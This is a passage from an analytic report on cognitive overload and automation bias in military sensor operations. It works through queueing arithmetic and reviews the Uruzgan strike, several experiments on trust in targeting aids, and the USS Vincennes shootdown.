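Researchers also record physiological signals such as pupil size, heart rhythm and brain activity. Kahneman and Beatty (1966), in *Pupil Diameter and Load on Memory*, found that people's pupils widened as they heard each digit of a string and narrowed as they repeated it. Researchers can record such signals continuously without interrupting the work. However, pupils also respond to a brighter screen, and a racing heart may come from fear or from running up stairs.

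None of these measures shows whether the operator has understood the situation. Endsley tested this by stopping simulations without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants what was there and what would happen next, but nobody can do this during a real attack.

### Why load grows faster than the number of streams

Two sensor streams can contradict each other. With n streams there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five streams allow 10 cross-checks and ten allow 45. An operator would not make all 45, because many of the pairs combine unrelated streams. But the operator must know which pairs matter, and may miss a contradiction between two streams that nobody compares.

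Waiting times rise steeply as well. The simplest model of a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has one operator who handles alerts in the order they arrive. Alerts come independently at a constant average rate. Handling times vary randomly around a fixed average in a particular pattern, the exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. The operator never tires or drops an alert. If λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ the number the operator can handle per hour, then

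share of time busy = λ/μ

average time to clear an alert = 1/(μ − λ)

The second figure includes waiting and handling. If alerts take 90 seconds each, μ is 40. The last column below shows how often an alert would take longer than seven minutes, roughly the time the Patriot crew had before the airliner or bomber was overhead.

| Alerts per hour | Operator busy | Average time to clear | Takes over 7 minutes |
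|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 31% |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes | 63% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 60 minutes | 89% |
| 40 or more | always | the backlog keeps growing | |

Suppose ten streams each produce three alerts an hour, and those 30 alerts keep the operator busy 75% of the time. Two more streams raise the total by 20%, to 36 alerts an hour, but alerts then take two and a half times as long to clear because they wait longer in the queue. Most of the operator's spare time is needed to keep the queue short, although a supervisor might reasonably see it as room for more work.

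Real operators can do better or worse than the model predicts. They deal with urgent alerts first, and their handling times may vary less. If every alert took exactly 90 seconds to handle, the average time to clear one at 30 an hour, including the wait, would be under four minutes. But attacks often come in groups, and overloaded people slow down. If the average handling time rises to 100 seconds, alerts arriving at 30 an hour take an average of 10 minutes each to clear, and the operator cannot keep up with 36 an hour. The operator can avoid this by rushing, but then makes more mistakes.

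### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan police and soldiers near Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, to find a suspected Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, and intercepted radio calls told fighters to prepare an attack. A few miles north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted three vehicles driving towards the village. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reconstructs what followed from a time-stamped transcript of the crews' conversations.

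At 4:55 a.m., the team's air controller, who directed aircraft from beside the ground commander, radioed that the vehicles were "bad" and that the team would have to work on getting enough evidence to engage them. Only their presence in the area connected the vehicles to the intercepted calls. The gunship crew could not make out any weapons, so they suggested sending a Predator drone, which had a better camera.

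The Predator's crew were at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The pilot talked to the air controller by radio while a sensor operator controlled the camera. A mission intelligence coordinator relayed assessments from screeners, the video analysts in Florida. The crew had colour or infrared video, which also went out across several military networks, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory. *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that at 5:31 the gunship's commander warned that he had fuel for at most five more minutes. After the gunship left, only the Predator crew were following the vehicles from the air.

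At 5:12, within minutes of arriving, the pilot reported "definite tactical movement" but no identifiable weapons. When the crew saw a cold patch on a man's chest, the pilot took it as a sign that the men were hiding weapons under their clothes. At 5:37 the coordinator said the screeners had seen at least one child near one of the vehicles. The sensor operator swore, asked for a still image and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to identify children but not rifles. Three minutes later the crew saw a scuffle and immediately told the air controller about the "potential use of human shields".

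Around 6:17 the passengers got out to pray, and the pilot took this as proof that they were Taliban. During the stop, the crew and the screeners both wrongly identified weapons. The vehicles then turned northwest, away from the troops, and the sensor operator attributed the turn to the road. At 7:08 the air controller thought the vehicles were either circling round to attack from the side or avoiding contact, which left out the possibility that the passengers were civilians.

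At 7:38 the pilot told the air controller that the screeners were reporting 21 military-aged males, no women and "two possible children". The screeners' original report had not included the word "possible". The air controller asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, the pilot passed this on as early teens, and the screeners agreed on "adolescents". Nobody had seen anything new, but by 7:40 the air controller was treating the children as possible fighters, replying that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

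Two helicopters destroyed the vehicles at about 8:46. The Predator crew expected the survivors to run, but they surrendered. Somebody reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and children within 25. Nobody in the vehicles had been armed. Most passengers were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers and people on their way to medical appointments. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Village elders named 23 dead, while the military investigation identified 15 or 16.

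Major General Timothy McHale led that investigation. The US Defense Department released his file of about 2,000 pages in 2011, in sections such as ACLU's *Uruzgan Investigation (Part 2 of 28)* (2011). He found that the Predator crew had failed to pass on screeners' assessments that could have prevented the strike. According to the summary released in May 2010, the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. Those signs included the two children seen before the strike (Stars and Stripes, *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*).

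McHale also blamed command posts in Afghanistan, which never gave the ground commander the analysis showing that the vehicles posed no threat. The commander approved the attack without a clear idea of who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

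The official summary listed failures of training, communication and decision-making, and the *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident on Feb. 21, 2010* (2010) added information exchange and experience, but neither mentioned overload. In January 2011, *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, by Thom Shanker and Matt Richtel in the New York Times, reported that Air Force and Army officials considered information overload an underlying cause. The crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of instant-message and radio exchanges, and did not give enough attention to the reports of children. A senior officer who had been briefed on the inquiry said anonymously that slowing down and thinking deliberately would have prevented the deaths.

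Holder's account suggests that expectations mattered more than the volume of information. The air controller had judged the vehicles hostile before the Predator arrived. The crew heard the report of a child, argued about it and asked for a review, so it was not lost among other messages. They had more than three hours to reconsider. Holder argues that they were looking for facts that would make a strike permissible, and so never seriously asked who the passengers were. He does not claim that they knowingly targeted civilians. He wrote the study for Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, and he acknowledges that one case cannot show how common such behaviour is.

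The direction of the mistakes also favours this reading. Overload alone should have made the crew miss signs of danger as well as signs of innocence. But Geographical Imaginations reports that one of McHale's investigators counted 19 passages suggesting a predisposition to confirm the target, and 13 in which the crew had altered the screeners' assessments accordingly. The crew's squadron commander objected that they had kept such remarks off the radio, and that the air controller had been leaning towards a strike before they did. Gregory finds merit in both positions. In his view, the crew inherited the interpretation and then strengthened it.

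Overload could still have contributed. Nobody measured the crew's cognitive load, and the transcript covers only speech, so it does not show how many typed messages they also had to follow. Load could have made it harder to abandon their first interpretation, since that meant going back over hours of video while new messages came in. Still, the evidence for expectation is stronger. Fewer messages might have helped the crew notice the children sooner, but they did notice them and did not change their minds.

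### Overload reaches smaller units

Officers were already complaining about the volume of data at the time. Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010), published the same month as the strike, quoted Brigadier General Thomas Cole, who ran the US Army's sensor programmes, telling an industry audience, "We have enough sensors." Cheap drones have since created the same problem for units with far fewer staff.

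In March 2026, officers of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a US Army unit based in Germany, described tests of counter-drone equipment (transcript in Wright, 2026, *2nd Cavalry Regiment*). Captain Cam Woodard said commanders on the ground were suffering "cognitive overload" because they had to fight on the ground and in the air at once. Major Andrew Kang said sound, radio-spectrum and visual data now reach troops and platoons. A troop commander has to use this data to choose a defence against a drone while also moving soldiers into position. For the next exercise, the regiment planned to bring about 60 pieces of equipment from 60 suppliers.

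Operating drones also adds to the load. Seck (2025), in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says*, reported that the Army was finding a limit to how many unmanned systems a unit can handle. Large headquarters face data overload too. The U.S. Army's *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation* calls on staff of the 101st Airborne Division to change how they manage it in their operations centre.

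The Air Force expects similar trouble when fighter pilots direct drones that fly alongside them. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that the service could drown people in data once it had connected everything (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Earlier proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter.

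These officers agree about the problem, but none gave a measurement of load or an error rate. Several were explaining why the military needs new software, so their statements are better evidence of what soldiers complain about than of how often overload causes mistakes.

### When fusion saves work and when it creates checking

Fusion lowers cognitive load when it correctly merges duplicate reports and the operator can act on the result without comparing the sources. Cropsey wants this kind of simplicity and compared it to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use.

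Fusion saves less time if the operator must confirm what the software has done. Suppose it merges 36 alerts an hour into 18. If each takes 90 seconds to handle, the average time to clear an alert, including waiting time, falls from 15 minutes to under three. But if the operator opens the original sources for every merged alert and needs three minutes for each, the average rises to 30 minutes, twice what it was before fusion. The operator is still busy 90% of the time.

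Checking an AI's label can also be harder than watching the video oneself. Someone who has watched from the start knows what happened before and after the moment in question, while a checker sees the label first, which may shape how they interpret the images. Reopening the same video also cannot show the checker what the camera missed. Jon Macaskill, a retired Navy SEAL commander, told Military Times (*The Pentagon wants 'decision advantage.' Is that enough?*, 2026) that the view from above is never the whole picture.

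Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands a US Army task force in Europe, said that units there might have to process more than 1,500 targets a day, which he called beyond human scope. Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI* reports that analysts review the software's output at several stages, and that the Army wants analysts and software to agree on as many as 90% to 95% of targets. At 90 seconds a target, reviewing 1,500 targets once would take 37.5 hours of work a day. With 95% agreement, analysts would dispute 75 targets, but they would have to examine all 1,500 to find them. As the software improves, the work becomes more like Mackworth's pointer test, with long runs of normal cases and an occasional error that is easy to miss.

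## When operators trust software too much or too little

An analyst who has to review 1,500 recommended targets a day cannot work out each one from scratch, so trusting the software to some extent is necessary and not in itself a mistake. Diagnosing automation bias, or its opposite, algorithm aversion, requires knowing how often the software is right and how often the analyst would be right alone.

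### When following advice is sensible

Suppose an operator has to decide whether aircraft are friendly or hostile. The operator alone is right 75% of the time, and a software aid is right 90% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the operator does no worse than usual on the aircraft that the aid gets wrong. Out of 1,000 aircraft, the results would be:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
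| Operator right | 675 | 75 |
| Operator wrong | 225 | 25 |

The operator and the aid disagree about 300 aircraft. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them must be right each time, and the aid is right in 225 cases, or 75%. An operator who always follows the aid will classify 900 aircraft correctly instead of 750, but will give up a correct answer 75 times. Following the aid is still the better policy, although an investigator who saw only one of those 75 cases might call it automation bias.

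If the aid is right only half the time, the operator and the aid would disagree about 500 aircraft, and the aid would be right about 125 of them, or 25%. An operator who always followed this aid would drop from 750 correct answers to 500.

If p is the operator's accuracy and a is the aid's, then

P(aid right | they disagree) = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

When an operator and a decision aid disagree, the aid is more likely to be right if it is the more accurate of the two. This comparison depends on their accuracy under the current conditions. An aid that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only half the time when an opponent jams the radar. An operator who always follows it relies on it sensibly most of the time but shows automation bias during the jamming.

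The example assumes independent errors, but an operator and an aid often look at the same blurred sensor image, which makes their agreement much less reassuring. Suppose they are both wrong about 80 aircraft instead of 25, while each is still as accurate as before. They would then agree about 810 aircraft and be wrong about nearly 10% of those, compared with under 4% if their errors were independent.

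It also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose friendly and hostile aircraft are equally common, and the aid calls an aircraft hostile but the operator thinks it is friendly. There is then a 75% chance that the aid is right. But if shooting down a friendly aircraft is again ten times as bad as missing a hostile one, the operator should still hold fire, and doing so would not be algorithm aversion.

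Sometimes the software is so much better than the person that the person should not intervene. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, gives an example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025). When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot monitors the launch but must keep both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Catapult launches are all much alike, so the Navy can learn how reliable the computer is. That is harder to learn for target identification, where conditions change and opponents try to deceive the sensors.

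### Why people stop checking

People tend to save effort where they can. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe this with the psychologists' term "cognitive miser." A decision aid gives the operator a finished answer, but checking it takes more effort, because the operator has to open the video or the radar record and think the case through.

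The more accurate the aid, the less often an operator who checks its output will find an error. If each check takes 90 seconds and the aid is wrong once in 10 cases, an operator finds an error after 15 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, finding an error takes two and a half hours, and at once in 1,000 it takes 25 hours. People who have found nothing for weeks are likely to check less, and so miss errors that would have made them more careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

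It is reasonable for an operator to check the aid less as experience shows it to be reliable. This becomes automation bias when the operator also stops checking in situations that the aid's record does not cover, such as the first appearance of a new type of aircraft.

Shared responsibility has a similar effect. People who cause a disaster by acting on their own judgement have to live with that. If they followed a machine, they can share the blame with it or with the superiors who approved its use. Dobos and colleagues call this moral buffering. An analyst may also send a doubtful target to the commander, believing the commander will examine it, while the commander assumes the analyst already has.

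But fear of blame can also make people reject advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who rejects a correct recommendation may therefore expect less blame than one who approves a strike on the wrong house. In air defence, however, failing to act could get the crew killed.

Cognitive load leaves operators less time for checking and makes it harder to remember an earlier detail that contradicts the label. Time pressure also worsens their judgement, which can justify relying more on the aid. Suppose the operator's accuracy falls from 75% to 60% in a rush while the aid's stays at 90%. The aid is then right in 86% of disagreements, up from 75%. But if the smoke or jamming that confuses the operator also reduces the aid's accuracy to 50%, the aid is right in only 40% of them. An operator in a hurry may be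 unable to tell which situation applies.

People reject good advice for other reasons. Dobos and colleagues point out that people have trusted their own eyes all their lives and have no such history with a new system. Dobos and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. A single early mistake is weak evidence against an aid, though, because one that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five cases.

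### The laboratory finding

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick established automation bias in the laboratory in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Their participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that also watched the instruments and recommended actions. Those without it did better at the monitoring task.

Participants with the computer made errors of omission, missing events when it did not prompt them. They also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations even though other instruments in front of them were accurate and contradicted it. Lack of information cannot explain either kind of error, because the participants could have read the instruments themselves.

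Kahn and colleagues draw on three later reviews that support the finding and add conditions. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) describe the same two kinds of error, and Lyell and Coiera add the effect of constantly high accuracy. Kahn and colleagues conclude from Romeo and Conti (2025) that people make fewer such errors when the design prompts them to check the output independently. They also warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

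The first two reviews appeared in a medical informatics journal. Few experiments had used military tasks until the past few years, when researchers began to run more of them.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by their features. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told after each whether they were right. They then judged ten more, with some features hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each.

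After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time.

Participants changed 23% of their answers. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. They argue that novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

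The evidence for the last part of that account is weak. The figures show how often people changed their answers, not whether the change was a mistake. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than the novices, so by this measure alone they could just as well be the most averse. Few participants were that knowledgeable. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest scores were close to 0.9.

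People were more likely to change their answers when the pictures were harder and they had less time. The increase was 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4.1 points when it came from a human, so the pressure made people rely more on advice in general rather than on machines in particular. Many had little ability to judge the pictures on their own. During practice, people averaged 2.65 right out of five, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%.

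In May 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft identification test from the earlier survey to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets' results differed from those of 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Horowitz and Kahn had previously argued that the public was a fair substitute for military personnel, because relatively junior staff identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect a difference.

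The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the comparison group. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the comparison group leaned the other way. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the comparison group, and how the adviser was described affected them more. In the paper's main comparison, they changed 8.5% of answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The comparison group changed 11.7% and 11.4%. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, but the cadets could not know that, so it was reasonable for them to give it more weight.

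Kahn and colleagues then measured how often people gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one, using only the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages seem too low because the researchers appear to have divided by all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone.

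The numbers of trials support this reading. Each participant had five easier pictures, and four ninths of the trials were meant to have AI advice. For 236 cadets, this gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 that the paper reports. If the AI was wrong in half of them, the error rate doubles:

| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 20 | 143 |
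| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials (arithmetic, assuming half) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Rate in the paper's model, which uses only wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows nearly match, so 8.3% and 18.2% are the better figures for how often wrong advice misled people. The cadets still made less than half as many of these errors. The real difference may be larger, because only people whose first answer was right could be misled this way, and the cadets probably started with more right answers.

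A more serious problem is that the paper's figures for algorithm aversion seem too high. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the comparison group in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups. The cadets' figure represents 229 trials, but the AI gave them correct advice in only about 258, and most of their first answers were probably already right. Even if the cadets had guessed, correct advice would have contradicted them only about 129 times, and at their practice accuracy, about 59 times.

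So in at least 100 of the 229 cases, and probably many more, a cadet must have been right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it, which is not aversion. This minimum comes from arithmetic on the published counts, not a new analysis of the data, but it shows that 44% and 45% are not rates of rejecting good advice. The study therefore does not establish that aversion was more common than bias, or that the cadets were as averse as everyone else.

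Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI protected the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The earlier survey was in 2022, so the cadets had had three more years to get used to AI tools. The cadets were volunteers, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the comparison group. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. That makes these explanations less likely, but a practice score from five pictures is a rough measure of skill.

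### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting, including its interface and functions. They ran two experiments in which a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel judged possible strikes. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the intelligence on a target came from either AI or human analysts, and the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI.

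*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study that found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property.

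One condition added explanations to the software's recommendation. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information eliminated the difference between the two sources. The paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, makes the more cautious claim that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. According to a reader's comment below that post, the explanation consisted of three items of source data for each strike. The same reader reports that people approved more strikes if they were male, politically conservative or vengeful towards the adversary, so the source of the intelligence was only one influence.

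Of these studies, this one is the closest to real targeting because serving personnel worked with a copy of a real system. It shows that they treated a recommendation differently when it came from software. But this is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as accurate as the officers. People with good reason to believe that human analysts make fewer mistakes should prefer the analysts' recommendations, especially when a mistake would kill many civilians.

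People can also rely too much on both officers and software. A person who approves 70% of weak recommendations from officers and 60% of those from software prefers the officers but approves far too many strikes either way. Comparing the two sources would not reveal this overreliance. To detect it, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew were wrong and count how often people approved them.

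Explanations have an ambiguous effect for the same reason. If people approve more AI-recommended strikes after seeing the source data, that is an improvement only if most of the additional strikes are lawful and correct. Seeing three items of data can help someone notice a weak case, but it can also make the case look thorough.

Another reader of Schneier's post doubted that people behave normally when researchers are watching. The reader contrasted the result with press reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from a system called Lavender. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

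### Australian trainees at a remote gun

The Australian Army funded experiments in which trainee officers had to decide whether to shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds with 81 participants in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to fire.

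The researchers made 24 video clips in which a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Half of the clips showed a rifle or a camera, and the other half showed a gun or a phone. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. A third of the clips had correct labels like those of object-recognition software, a third had wrong labels, and a third had none.

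The labels made no statistically significant difference in the first round, when trainees made the correct decision 77.6% of the time. The researchers suspected that the clips had been too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with 27 new participants. Correct decisions fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. In the blurred rifle-and-camera clips, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2%) than with right ones (69.4%), probably by chance.

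Most trainees remained confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. The researchers had told them beforehand that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

Half of the labels were wrong, so a trainee who is right about 75% of the time should ignore them, as in the worked example, because the labels would be right in only a quarter of disagreements. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless treat the trainees' loss of trust as a sign of how fragile trust in AI is. They propose using labels that are right 80% of the time in future. Trainees would then do better to follow the labels when the two disagreed, and ignoring them would indicate aversion.

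The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. For blurred clips of a person in military clothing carrying a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Even this gap of more than 17 percentage points was not statistically significant. A 2023 pilot study by the same team had suggested that labels had some influence.

### Why the results differ

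The laboratory studies found automation bias, the aircraft tests found some, the Israeli experiments found a preference for humans, and the Australian experiments found no effect. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants were doing different things.

In the aircraft tests, people gave their own answer before they heard the advice. They then had an answer to defend, which probably made them less likely to follow wrong advice than someone who sees the software's label first, as operators usually do. In the Israeli study, participants received a recommendation about a target that they had not found themselves. The Australian trainees watched the stranger directly, and the label only named the object in the stranger's hand, with no instruction to fire.

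The stakes also differed. Misidentifying a picture of an aircraft has no consequences. Approving a strike that may kill civilians is a much more serious decision, even in a simulation, and refusing is the easy way to avoid guilt. But a crew that believes a missile is heading towards them may die if they don't fire. The same officer could therefore be reluctant to accept a target recommendation in a headquarters and quick to accept a "hostile" label at an air-defence console. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft after their system had misidentified them.

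Time pressure in the experiments was mild. Participants in the aircraft tests had at least 7 seconds to look at a single picture. Some Australian trainees found their 20-second clips too slow and felt no urgency. They had plenty of time to look for themselves, which may be why they didn't need the labels.

All of these were also tests or surveys without real consequences. On duty, people have superiors who may want faster decisions, and colleagues who have already approved similar targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such procedures will make the same errors as one with automation bias, but the cause lies with the commanders who wrote them, and experiments on individuals cannot detect this.

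Participants in the aircraft and Australian studies made only ten or twelve decisions, too few for habits to form. Small error rates also matter more when analysts review many recommendations. If 75 of 1,500 recommendations in a day were wrong and analysts accepted 8.3% of the wrong ones, as the cadets did, about six wrong targets would get through every day. At the comparison group's rate of 18.2%, about 14 would. These figures only illustrate the scale, since a picture test is weak evidence of how often a trained analyst would make such errors.

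Finally, the newer experiments provide almost no evidence about errors of omission. In the aircraft tests, people who received no advice had no chance to change their answer, so the researchers could not measure the effect of software failing to give advice. The Australian clips without labels come closer to testing this, but each clip showed one stranger who was obviously the person to watch, so nobody needed an alert to notice them. An operator with a dozen screens may depend entirely on the software to decide which one to look at, and if it misses an attacker, the operator has no wrong recommendation to question.

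### The untested case: a long shift with many streams

None of the newer military experiments tested an operator who works for hours with several sensor streams and an aid that is nearly always right. The causes of automation bias should be strongest in this situation, because the operator is tired and busy, has seen the aid succeed hundreds of times, and rarely gains anything from checking it. Mackworth's subjects, who had only a single pointer to watch, became less reliable within an hour.

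The experiments also left out most of the difficulties that fusion software adds. Participants judged a single picture, clip or target file. They did not have to decide whether two tracks were the same aircraft, or notice that a label shown with high confidence depended on one old report. They also did not work in a crew, where one person's acceptance of a label can persuade the next person. The participants in the West Point and Australian studies were mostly students in their early twenties, so the results may not hold for experienced sergeants or senior commanders.

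Such an experiment would take each participant many hours. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases, an operator has to handle about 2,000 recommendations before researchers can observe 20 responses to wrong ones. At 30 an hour, this takes 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts. Researchers can save time by making the aid wrong more often, as they did in the aircraft and Australian studies. But then participants learn to distrust it, and researchers can no longer observe how people behave with software they have come to trust.

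## Air-defence crews that misread a combined picture

Investigations of real engagements supply some of what the experiments lack, because they describe trained crews who watched several sensor streams on real equipment and had minutes to decide. The cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988. Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet and narrowly missed another.

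These crews used automated combat systems that follow written rules, not modern machine learning, so the systems' error rates are a poor guide to those of a newer AI system. But operators of a newer system would be in the same position as these crews, who had to decide whether to believe a label and could not always tell whether a sensor was working. The cases show how such errors arise, but not how often, because investigators study the engagements that went wrong.

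### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran-Iraq War. It carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missile controls. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter, and the Vincennes began shelling them. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, with about 290 people on board. Its route led towards the ship.

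The ship's computers recorded radar and IFF data on magnetic tape, along with most of the buttons that operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared these tapes with what the crew remembered for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| | On the tapes | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
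| Altitude | Climbed steadily from 900 to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 6,000 to 8,000 feet when the ship fired |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, as used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed in the last minute | About 380 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 37 kilometres wide | Veering off to attack |

The first error was a wrong IFF reading. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The identification operator saw a Mode II reply on a separate readout and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The ship's main computers, which assigned each IFF reply to a track, recorded no Mode II reply from this aircraft.

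The separate readout showed replies from the area the operator had selected, which was Bandar Abbas. The selection did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so he had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, although nobody could confirm this. If so, the operator gave the airliner the military aircraft's identity, an error the main computers did not make.

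After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported on air tracks, queried the aircraft again. He received only a Mode III reply but remained convinced that it was an F-14. Another operator then added the tag "F-14" to the track on the large screens. Anyone who looked up could easily have mistaken the tag for a sensor identification.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and they had flown patrols from 07:00 GMT on each of the previous two days. The airliner took off at 06:47, close to the time those patrols had started. Intelligence reports had also warned of an attack over the weekend of 4 July. The identification operator checked a list of commercial flights, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the list.

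Recent experience was also misleading. In the month before, American ships in the region had radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But those figures cover only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area of one control centre, in Oman, in a single week. A crew who judged by past challenges would have greatly underestimated the chance that an unknown aircraft was an airliner.

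The crew took the aircraft's failure to answer the ship's warnings as another sign of hostility. But the ship sent about half of the warnings on a military frequency that airliners would not answer, according to the briefing for arriving ships. It sent others on the civil emergency frequency to an "unknown aircraft" with a given course and speed, so the pilots might not have realised that the warnings were meant for them. Fogarty found that the standard warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft a ship was calling.

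#### The false descent

The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it from a small numerical display at a console. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was directing the gun battle and relied on an experienced officer beside him for the air picture.

In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending. He repeated his reports whenever there was a gap on the internal voice circuit, eventually shouting them. The officer beside Rogers relayed this without checking the numerical display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The officer later said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable.

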